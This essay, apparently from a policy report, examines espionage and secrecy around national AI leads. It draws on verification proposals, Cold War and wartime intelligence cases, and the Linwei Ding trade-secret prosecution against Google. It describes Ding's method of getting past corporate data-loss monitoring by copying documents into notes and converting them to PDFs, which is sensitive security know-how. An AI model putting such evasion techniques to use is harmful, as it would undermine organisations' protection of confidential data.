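A state with a secret lead also has to decide whether to reveal it. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied that choice for secret military capabilities in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). Revealing a capability can impress a rival and give the state political leverage, but it also lets the rival prepare a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability when the rival could do little to counter it and when the state has others to fall back on.

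By that reasoning, a state with a young and vulnerable AI lead should keep quiet. Its rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centre, and it probably has no second lead. It might reveal the lead later, once the project was too well protected to stop. MAIM strengthens the motive for early silence because it makes sabotage the penalty for a visible bid. Arnold expects states to go further and spread disinformation that understates their progress. This would target the spies MAIM relies on.

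The spying state also faces Green and Long's choice, because a source inside a rival laboratory is a secret capability too. Acting on the source's information can expose the source. Suppose only twelve people know that a model has passed an important internal test, and a foreign government protests about it three days later. The laboratory's counterintelligence staff now have twelve suspects. If a second protest concerns a meeting that only four of them attended, four suspects remain.

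A government can reduce that danger, but each way of doing so has a drawback. It can wait until more people know the secret, but then it has less time to act. It can look for a satellite image or a purchase record that would plausibly explain how it found out, although such evidence may not exist for a breakthrough in software. It can make its accusation vague, but then the rival can deny it and allies have little reason to believe it.

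Deterrence makes the problem worse, because a state has to convince its rivals that it can see into their laboratories without revealing how. If it uses the same insider or break-in both to observe a project and to damage it, the first act of sabotage may cut off the information it needs to decide whether and how to escalate.

### Spies in proposals for verified agreements

States could agree to limit AI development instead of threatening each other, but people who design such agreements still expect spies to be needed. In an open race, large training runs are normal, so a foreign intelligence service must judge how good a rival's models are. But under an agreement that bans certain training or research, it only has to learn whether a banned project exists.

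That question is easier because there are fewer innocent explanations for what a source sees. If the false-alarm rate in the earlier example fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, a single report would raise the probability from 5 percent to 76 percent. But the covert project would try harder to hide, so the rate of true reports might fall too.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated the feasibility of dozens of methods. They gave human intelligence their top rating, "High", and estimated that states could set it up in under a year. This category included spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities. They also listed cyber operations and the interception of communications, aimed at AI developers, data centres and chip producers. They rated tamper-resistant hardware that would check what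 AI chips are doing "Medium" and estimated that it would take two to five years. States could therefore use spies long before most of the technology that might replace them is ready.

The "high" rating for human intelligence means that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle to using it. They had low confidence in most of their ratings, which assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, but worldwide. The high score for technical feasibility is unsurprising, since agencies have recruited agents for centuries. It does not measure how often an agent would notice a covert AI project and get a believable report out.

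A more direct judgement of usefulness appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities, and they rated ways of finding the chips:

| Who is searching | Human intelligence and interviews | Whistleblower programmes |
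|---|---|---|
| A government, inside its own borders | Very useful for clusters of 100 or more top chips, less so for clusters of 16 | Somewhat useful, but not to be relied on |
| Other states, checking on that government | Somewhat useful, but not to be relied on | Very useful |

The roles are reversed because a government can freely interview its own technicians and equipment suppliers, while foreign inspectors could do little more than spot checks. Whistleblowers can give outsiders information they could not get any other way. Scher and colleagues add that even a carefully compartmentalised state project employs many people, any of whom might come forward.

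Their optimism about whistleblowers depends on the assumption that states would sign the treaty only once alarm about AI was widespread, so that many people on a secret project would be alarmed too. An engineer on a covert project today, who believes that it is keeping their country safe, has less reason to talk. The ratings also concern hidden chips. A person who has seen a hall full of servers can report it without understanding what runs on them, but a witness to a covert lead in a known laboratory must understand the work to report it.

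The search is harder when states are looking for banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. Scher judges whistleblowers and intelligence gathering likely to be the most effective against covert projects. But he thinks AI research is harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because only its chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace. He cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

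So human sources rank first partly because the alternatives are poor. To recruit more of them, Scher suggests large rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A financial regulator can pay the reward out of the exposed company's fine, but an international AI agency would have to find the money elsewhere if the culprit were a major power.

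Hardware-based proposals also include a role for spies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a protected second processor that could prove to other states how their owners had used them. A state could defeat the system by tampering with the devices or building a secret data centre from unregistered chips. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for such cheating and report it to an international body, much as they already do with nuclear technology. An agency would have to share its evidence with officials from many countries, perhaps including the one it was accusing, so it might withhold details to protect its source.

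Inspections could help with that problem, because a tip that is too weak or too sensitive to publish may still be enough to direct inspectors to the right place. Their findings then become the public evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its members to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has yet demanded one.

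## The historical record: secret programmes that spies found or missed

Soviet spies found the American atomic bomb project when it had barely begun, and American analysts later misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have its own bomb. Germany never accepted that Britain was reading its ciphers. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for about fifteen years, and an Iraqi refugee convinced the US government that Iraq had such a programme when it did not. Historians now know enough about all five cases to say how long the secret was kept, who reported it, whether anyone believed the report, and whether the rival used what it learned to catch up.

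### Moscow and the Manhattan Project

Classified reports on foreign atomic research began to reach Moscow in the autumn of 1941, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). The reports included a copy of the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee told its government that an atomic bomb was feasible. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a British civil servant and one of the Soviet agents later known as the Cambridge Five, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. The US Army did not set up the Manhattan Project until August 1942.

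Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, distrusted these reports. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, he thought the British and Americans were probably luring the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end. More material from Cairncross, and later from someone working on the British bomb, removed some of his doubts.

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, correctly inferred without any spies that the United States had a secret project, because American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. In 1942 he wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov didn't reply, so Flerov wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

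Flerov could infer so much from missing papers because physicists normally published everything. When Leo Szilard tried to patent his early ideas about chain reactions in Britain, his colleagues were suspicious and found scientific secrecy alien (Physics Today, 1976). Even so, Flerov's inference was less certain than it looks in hindsight. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work. American research might have stopped for the same reason, since many American physicists had gone to work on radar.

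The same method works poorly on AI companies, which began withholding research details years ago for commercial reasons. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method in 2023, but a rival could infer little from this because commercial competition was enough to explain it. Silence about a single technique might be more informative. If a dozen specialists in one technique stopped publishing on it within a few months and all stayed at the same company, an analyst would have a reason to look harder, but would not know whether the technique worked.

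Moscow had two independent signs of a secret bomb project by the spring of 1942, but its response was small. On September 28 the State Defence Committee ordered scientists to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible. Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory that had about 100 people in 1944, including support staff. He could read the intelligence reports but could not show them to his colleagues.

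On September 29, 1944, after a month studying 3,000 pages of new material, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the effort abroad was unprecedented in the history of science and that the Soviet one remained "completely unsatisfactory". He wanted more support. Beria issued an instruction to his spies the same day. Boris Merkulov, the commissar for state security, replied that his agency was continuing to gather more detailed information about uranium work abroad (Merkulov, 1944, *Letter from Boris Merkulov*).

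Stalin ordered a crash programme on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and almost four years after the first reports. He may have believed the reports and still delayed, because in 1942 German armies were advancing deep into the Soviet Union, which had little to spare for a weapon that might never work. But by late 1944 the Germans were in retreat, the reports were detailed, and Kurchatov was still pleading for equipment.

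By then the spying had gone far beyond detection. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had begun spying in Britain, went to America to work on the bomb and sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium design in June 1945. Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, had offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, at 19. *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics* opens with an April 1945 cable in which Moscow called one batch of Fuchs's information "of great value" and followed up with technical questions.

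*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history written to draw lessons for AI, reports that spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's workforce but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them gave Moscow the plutonium bomb design. Having two sources reassured Soviet scientists, who feared that the information was planted and worried about what would happen to them if the test failed. Security officers on the Manhattan Project had put much of their effort into hiding it from the American public and Congress. They succeeded, and they also kept it secret from Germany and Japan.

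The stolen design mattered because the Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. A simple uranium bomb needs a rare form of the metal that is laborious to separate, especially from poor ore. The Soviet Union could breed plutonium from the ore it had, and the design showed how to make plutonium explode by squeezing a core of it with conventional explosives. The theft of information thus weakened the Allies' attempt to control materials. Stolen methods could weaken controls on AI chips in the same way, by letting a rival do more with fewer chips.

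Historians disagree about how much time the theft saved:

- Holloway put a Soviet bomb without espionage at 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than the real one.
- Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, gives a year or two.
- Kovalchuk and her colleagues say about a year. They work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, which has an obvious interest in crediting its scientists.
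- Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, doubts that it saved any, because Soviet scientists had to check everything the spies sent. He concedes that it "saved much uncertainty".

These figures are informed guesses, because nobody calculated them from a model of how the Soviet programme would have gone without spies. A saving of one to three years seems the most plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. The Soviet Union also learned a great deal without spying. Five days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that Soviet engineers used as a guide and checklist.

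Stolen information could also waste time. Fuchs had reported on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that turned out to be wrong, and Soviet scientists worked on a version of them until early 1954, when they gave up. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), reviews Russian archival evidence that Fuchs's material prompted Soviet interest in the weapon but never led to a workable design. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, used an original design. Fuchs had passed on the mistaken ideas in good faith, although Beria had feared that the West would deliberately lure his scientists into a dead end.

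In Washington, the theft strengthened the case for moving faster. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, before Fuchs's confession that month could have influenced him. But the weapon's supporters then argued that the work was urgent because Fuchs might have given the Soviet Union a head start. The government did not prosecute Hall, because its evidence came from decrypted Soviet cables and it did not want to reveal that it could read them.

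### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence was much worse at seeing the Soviet bomb coming. The job of predicting it fell to the Office of Reports and Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces its forecasts, and Burr adds the last one:

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
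| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | The same |
| September 20, 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949. The last forecast in the table, made three weeks later, still put the test in the future.

The analysts misjudged the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The country had no rich ore, and Western governments were restricting exports of equipment for processing low-grade ore. The analysts used pre-war geological surveys to calculate how much uranium the Soviet Union could have, and American experience to calculate how long it would need to build a bomb. They did not know about deposits in the Urals that Soviet miners were working by 1946.

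One good spy was a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported in December 1946 that his plant had begun making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, roughly a hundred times what the entire United States produced. Calcium of that purity is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. In mid-1947 a source at the plant supplied shipping papers for three rail cars bound for a Soviet uranium works. Wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures, and the CIA tested samples and confirmed that the calcium was suitable for extracting uranium.

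That much calcium could have yielded as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In a June 1947 report, American analysts acknowledged that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because the estimated Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They relied on this doubtful estimate even though a well-placed source contradicted it.

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, trusted hard data and were not used to reports from agents. They also got little attention from their superiors. None of the about 80 estimates that the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

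Some accurate intelligence was misleading. The CIA knew that the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale, which can be used to run a plutonium reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the CIA did not know Soviet scientists had chosen graphite instead.

The analysts also made no allowance for theft. Successful Soviet spying caused much of the American surprise in 1949, yet as late as July 1950, months after Fuchs had confessed, they held that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. A country that doesn't know what it has lost to spies, or won't believe it, will overestimate its own lead.

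On September 3, 1949, a US Air Force weather plane picked up evidence of a Soviet atomic test that analysts had missed. The plane was flying from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. This was the American detection network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had set off the previous 111. Scientists examined the dust, including samples from further flights, and rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. On September 9 the CIA's director could tell Truman only of "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. Two weeks later the scientists had identified a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to within a few days, and Truman announced the news.

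The network had been running routinely only since the spring, and Holloway thinks the test might have stayed secret without it. Moscow had wanted to keep the test secret because it feared spurring the United States to build more weapons, and it did not know that anyone could detect an explosion from so far away. Soviet spies in the British embassy soon explained how. Much as Moscow had feared, the announcement helped to prompt NSC 68, an American government paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending.

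The network was useful despite raising 111 false alarms before a true one, because each alarm was easier to check than most reports from human sources. The Air Force could collect more air and send it to a second laboratory, and the result did not depend on anyone's honesty.

### Bletchley Park

From early 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a growing share of the German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians had broken an earlier version in 1932 and shared their methods in 1939. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley by the end of the war, but Germany never accepted that they were reading its Enigma messages. The public learned of the codebreaking only in the 1970s.

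Germany had plenty of hints that the Allies were reading Enigma messages. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected several times that the Allies knew too much about where his submarines were. Each time, the navy's experts investigated, declared the cipher safe and blamed radar, direction-finding or treachery. In August 1943 a source with a contact in the US Navy Department reported through Switzerland that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats. The experts rejected that too, because they knew how many settings Enigma had and could not imagine anyone searching them fast enough.

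The British encouraged such mistakes. When they learned a supply ship's route from a decrypted message, they often flew a reconnaissance plane within sight of the ship before attacking, so that the Germans would think the plane had found it.

Germany's suspicions about Enigma's security could hurt the Allies even if Germany never confirmed them. In February 1942 the U-boat fleet added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines, partly as a precaution, and Bletchley could not read most of that traffic until December. A state that half believes a warning may take a simple precaution that removes much of its rival's advantage, without learning that the advantage was real.

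The Soviet Union did find out that Britain could read the ciphers, because Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, smuggled decrypted German messages to his Soviet handler. The messages gave Moscow intelligence, including on German air forces before the battle of Kursk, but not the ability to read the ciphers itself. Historians disagree about how much the messages mattered in the battle, partly because Britain was officially passing on some of the same intelligence with its origin disguised.

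Moscow nearly rejected this source. In October 1943 intelligence headquarters told its London station that the Cambridge Five were probably double agents, according to KGB files that Christopher Andrew and the defector Vasili Mitrokhin described in 1999. The agents had delivered so many secrets, and so little about British spies in the Soviet Union, that headquarters suspected a trick and sent a team to London to follow them. It regained confidence in them the next year, after other sources supported much of their material. An analyst who expects deception may trust a source less because its information is so good.

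### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or make such weapons. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories and factories that developed them. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked for it. Many of the buildings looked like pharmaceutical plants, and some did make medicines.

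Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who examined the evidence for the US government, found the Soviet account plausible. He went to Sverdlovsk in the early 1990s, and in 1994 he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Settling the cause took fifteen years even though dozens of people had died, and nothing at Sverdlovsk pointed directly to the civilian network.

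Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed that network in October 1989, when he defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described a far larger programme than Western governments had imagined, including work on antibiotic-resistant plague. British specialists found him credible because he had managed the work and could answer their technical questions. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors complained in Moscow.

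Soviet officials denied everything. They let Western experts visit four sites in January 1991, but only after staff had had months to clean up. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. That year, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

The secret of Biopreparat had therefore held for about fifteen years until Pasechnik revealed it. No Western service appears to have recruited him, and he came forward because he had grown to hate the work. His information did not help the West to catch up, since the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and had no wish to match the Soviet ones. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of detection without erosion.

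American deception may have helped to keep the programme going. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, argued in 2000 that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons work after 1969. If he is right, the FBI encouraged a real programme that the West then failed to detect. The evidence that the deception had this effect is thin, as Soviet leaders had other reasons to want the weapons.

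### "Curveball" and Iraq

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on lorries fitted out as biological weapons factories. The Germans passed almost 100 reports to the United States, where he was codenamed "Curveball", but did not let American officers question him. On February 5, 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, used his claims to make the case for war to the United Nations Security Council. The invasion of Iraq began six weeks later.

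There were no mobile factories. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that American intelligence had based its judgement that they existed almost entirely on Curveball's claims. Other sources had seemed to corroborate him, including another Iraqi whom American defence intelligence had already labelled a fabricator. Many of the people using the second man's claims never received that warning.

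Analysts had also seen satellite images of a wall blocking the route that Curveball said the lorries took in and out of a building. They supposed that the wall was temporary or that the Iraqis had put it there to fool satellites. The analysts kept the evidence that fitted what they already expected, even though it came from a bad source. Analysts had done the same at Bitterfeld, when they trusted geology over a good source.

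Previous failures had shaped that expectation. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than Western intelligence had realised. Analysts who remembered that mistake were reluctant to take a lack of evidence as reassurance, especially when the government had lied before. In 2004 American officers finally questioned Curveball and withdrew his reports. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

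### The five cases compared

| Case | How long the secret held | Who or what revealed it | Did the rival believe it? | Did it narrow the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from Moscow | Hardly at all; reports came before the project began | Cairncross, Fuchs, Hall and others; Flerov by inference | Partly at first, fully after Hiroshima | Yes, probably by one to three years |
| First Soviet bomb, from Washington | About four years for the crash programme; five days for the test | Bitterfeld source, then air filters | Not the source; yes, once laboratories had tested the dust | No |
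| Bletchley Park, from Berlin | The whole war | U-boat losses, a report through Switzerland | No | Only when Germany changed its machines as a precaution |
| Bletchley Park, from Moscow | Until 1942 at the latest | Cairncross | Yes, with a period of serious doubt | Slightly, through the decrypts |
| Biopreparat, from the West | About fifteen years | Pasechnik, then Alibek | Yes, by British specialists first | No |
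| Iraqi mobile factories | There was no secret | Curveball | Yes | There was no gap |

In most of these cases, someone had reported the truth well before the rival government accepted it. Better access would not have helped the analysts who dismissed Bitterfeld or the German naval experts who dismissed the warning from Switzerland. Biopreparat is the exception, because Western governments had no one inside who could tell them what the laboratories were for.

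Beliefs changed fastest when someone could check the claim independently. Analysts had been wrong about the Soviet bomb for three years when fallout collected on a filter settled the question in three weeks. People who knew the science could question Pasechnik, but the Americans who relied on Curveball could not question him. A claim about a hidden AI model would be easiest to check if the source could bring out something to test, such as the answer to a problem that no public model could solve.

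The Manhattan Project is the only case in which spies clearly did much to close a gap, and conditions unusually favoured them. Many of the world's best physicists sympathised with the Soviet Union, which was an ally at the time, and the project needed talent too much to turn it away. Most of the spies acted out of ideology, and no state now has that kind of following among AI researchers. National loyalty and money could partly take its place.

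### What the record leaves out

Nobody can work out from these cases how often spies find secret programmes. Historians cannot study a programme that rivals never detected and its owner never disclosed. Intelligence services also hide their successes to protect their sources. The public would have learned about Bletchley Park even later if the British government had kept silent past the 1970s. The best-kept secrets are the most likely to be missing from the record, so the average time that known programmes stayed secret is probably shorter than the average for all programmes.

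False alarms also have a selection problem. We know that Curveball was wrong because an army occupied Iraq and inspectors searched it. Without the invasion, his reports might still be on file as credible but unconfirmed. Cases also become famous because something went badly wrong, so a spy who correctly reports that a rival is doing nothing special is rarely written about.

One partial remedy is to look at programmes that came to light for reasons unrelated to spying, such as a lost war or a change of government, because historians can see these whether or not foreign services found them first. Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 is one example, and foreign intelligence missed much of it. Another is South Africa's. Foreign governments had suspected the country of seeking nuclear weapons since the 1970s, but they learned that it had built six only when its president announced in 1993 that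 it had dismantled them. Two programmes are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they suggest that outsiders often know a secret programme exists without knowing how far it has got, which is the harder question for AI too.

### From factories to software

Most of these programmes were physical. The Soviet atomic industry employed hundreds of thousands of people in the late 1940s, including builders, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. It needed ore, graphite, trains and very pure calcium, and its first bomb test spread radioactive dust across the Pacific. AI chips look much the same from outside whatever they run, so an AI laboratory has no equivalent of the fallout or of the Bitterfeld calcium, which had only one plausible use. Even with all that evidence available, American intelligence was badly wrong about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb,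 which is discouraging for anyone hoping to date a software advance from outside.

Theft may be more useful in AI than it was for the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb's design in June 1945 but needed four more years to build the reactors, make the plutonium and test the weapon. A rival with stolen model weights and enough chips could use the model without a comparable delay.

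*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter most if AI advances through a few key insights, and less if it advances mainly through building larger models. That is reasonable for stolen ideas but less convincing for stolen weights, since a thief who copies them gets the result of the computing without paying for it. The argument is stronger for *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. An experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running, for example, is hard to learn from a stolen document. Spies could try to bring the researcher home instead, but Moscow never fully trusted the agents it brought back from the Manhattan Project.

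Of these cases, Bletchley Park is the closest to a lead in AI. Its machines were hidden in huts and outstations, and the advantage showed mainly in its results, as Allied convoys avoided submarines and Axis supply ships sank. A state that used a secret model to break into foreign networks or design better weapons would also produce results that its rivals would have to explain. Germany's experts saw such results for years, but kept explaining them in ways that let them go on trusting Enigma.

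## Court records: prosecutions for stolen chip and model secrets

A criminal trial can put sworn evidence about a theft from an AI company on the public record within two or three years, whereas archives can take decades to open. The fullest record of this kind comes from *United States v. Linwei Ding*, the case of a Google engineer who copied secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while he was setting up a business in China. The trial established what he took and how long Google failed to notice, but the jury did not have to consider whether the files would have shown the Chinese government how far ahead Google was.

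### What Ding took from Google

In 2019, Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon, to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 until May 2, 2023. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them.

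This simple method got past Google's monitoring software. According to The Wire China, a member of the company's security team testified that the copying removed authors' names and folder locations, which the software used to recognise sensitive documents. Google also recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, so if its software had flagged only one in 10,000, staff would have had 600 alerts to check daily.

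News reports give very different totals for the theft, mostly because they count different things:

| Material | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Ding uploaded between spring 2022 and spring 2023 | 1,255 | About 14,000 |
| The part that prosecutors called trade secrets | 105 | 2,425 |

The total of 1,255 appears in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, and the precise figures in the second row come from The Wire China's report. The phrase "more than two thousand pages" in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, refers to the second row. Some reports still give the figure of 500 files that prosecutors used early in the case and raised to more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment.

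Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs, along with their machines and software. Two cover Google's systems that use another company's graphics processors (GPUs), and two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. No category covers a model's weights, a training method or test results.

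The public record contains much less about the other 1,150 documents. Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the models that ran in the data centres, so the files may have included some of it. But prosecutors would have had good reason to charge him with stealing model secrets if they had found any, and their charges covered only secrets about chips, machines and networks.

### Two companies and a tip-off

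A recruiter had been introducing Ding to Chinese companies since 2021, with little success. After one interview, the recruiter passed on the company's worry that Google's engineers may not adapt well elsewhere because Google builds so much of its technology in-house.

In June 2022, about three weeks after Ding's first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. In August its chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him to tell the company's software team about Google's internal document library. Ding wanted to wait until he was back in China. He told Yuan that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job.

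Ding spent almost five months in China that winter, while still a Google employee, and helped Rongshu look for investors. Several leading venture funds met with the company and declined to invest. One wanted more technical detail to judge whether the plan was feasible. Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023.

He then started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to sell software that makes thousands of AI chips work together as one supercomputer. On May 30 he applied to MiraclePlus, a prestigious Chinese start-up programme. Prosecutors alleged that he listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee, supplied an email address he had set up himself, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the reference call. They also alleged that his product demonstration was a video of himself explaining Google's technology. MiraclePlus accepted him, and on November 24 he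 showed investors in Beijing a slide in which he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

In early December Ding uploaded 66 more files, and Google noticed for the first time. Some of the files contained information about employees, so security staff suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. On December 8 an investigator called Ding, who was in China. He said that he had no other job, and he signed a statement saying that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads.

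That same week, an intern was swiping Ding's badge at a Google building in California to make it look as if he was at work. Google had a system for comparing badge records with the location of an employee's computer, but it failed to flag the mismatch.

In late December, someone outside Google, whose identity isn't public, told the company about the presentation in Beijing. About an hour later, security staff cut off Ding's access, searched his logs and found the uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

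About 19 months had passed since the first upload, well over twice as long as OpenAI kept GPT-4 private. Google's monitoring caught 66 files and missed 1,255, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft. Google found the rest only because Ding had publicly advertised himself, which an agent of an intelligence service would have had no reason to do. In 2022 and 2023, an insider at Google who avoided publicity could probably have kept copying documents for longer than companies usually keep a new model private. Google may well have tightened its monitoring since.

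### How 14 convictions became seven

The original indictment, in March 2024, contained four counts of trade-secret theft. By the trial in January 2026 there were 14, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories.

Both crimes require a stolen trade secret, but they differ in the state of mind prosecutors must prove. For theft, the thief must have intended someone other than the owner to profit, and known or intended that the owner would be harmed. For *economic espionage*, the thief must have known or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government, one of its agents, or a "foreign instrumentality", which is any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates.

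Ding's lawyers asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges because no government had sponsored the theft and Ding had never disclosed the secrets. Chhabria refused, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He held that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to a government could be strategic or even reputational. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding had wanted to help the Chinese state rather than himself.

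The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for about three hours. In June Chhabria rejected several challenges to the verdict, including a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but he put off deciding whether Ding had meant to benefit China. On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

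The espionage case failed because the thefts in the charges had ended by April 2023, while most of Ding's known dealings with Chinese state bodies came that autumn. In November he discussed an investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and visited a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. Around early December he applied to a government talent programme and promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

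Prosecutors argued that Ding could have planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" for a jury to find that Ding had that intention when he uploaded the files, and said the intention was very hard to infer from what he did months later.

December 2023 would have been a better date for the prosecutors to use. Ding was courting state customers by then, and that month he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. But the prosecutors had not presented that download to the jury as a theft, and Chhabria doubted that they could rely on it afterwards. Ding's lawyer said that the prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences". Chhabria's order, which Mint quotes, concerned only what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023.

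The ruling is therefore narrower than it sounds. The Next Web's article describes it as a finding that prosecutors never proved Ding was working for China, but he could have been guilty without working for anyone. The ruling also does not settle what he intended by December. A court has to decide what a thief intended when he copied a file, which matters less to a counterintelligence officer than where the file might end up.

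Ding's clumsiness may have helped him. Chhabria wrote that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to the legal reporter Atkins (2026). The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government. A skilled spy would look more purposeful but leave less evidence, so might be no easier to convict.

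On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria thought that too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property. Ding must also pay a little over $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit, which both rely on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, report that he was also fined $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500.

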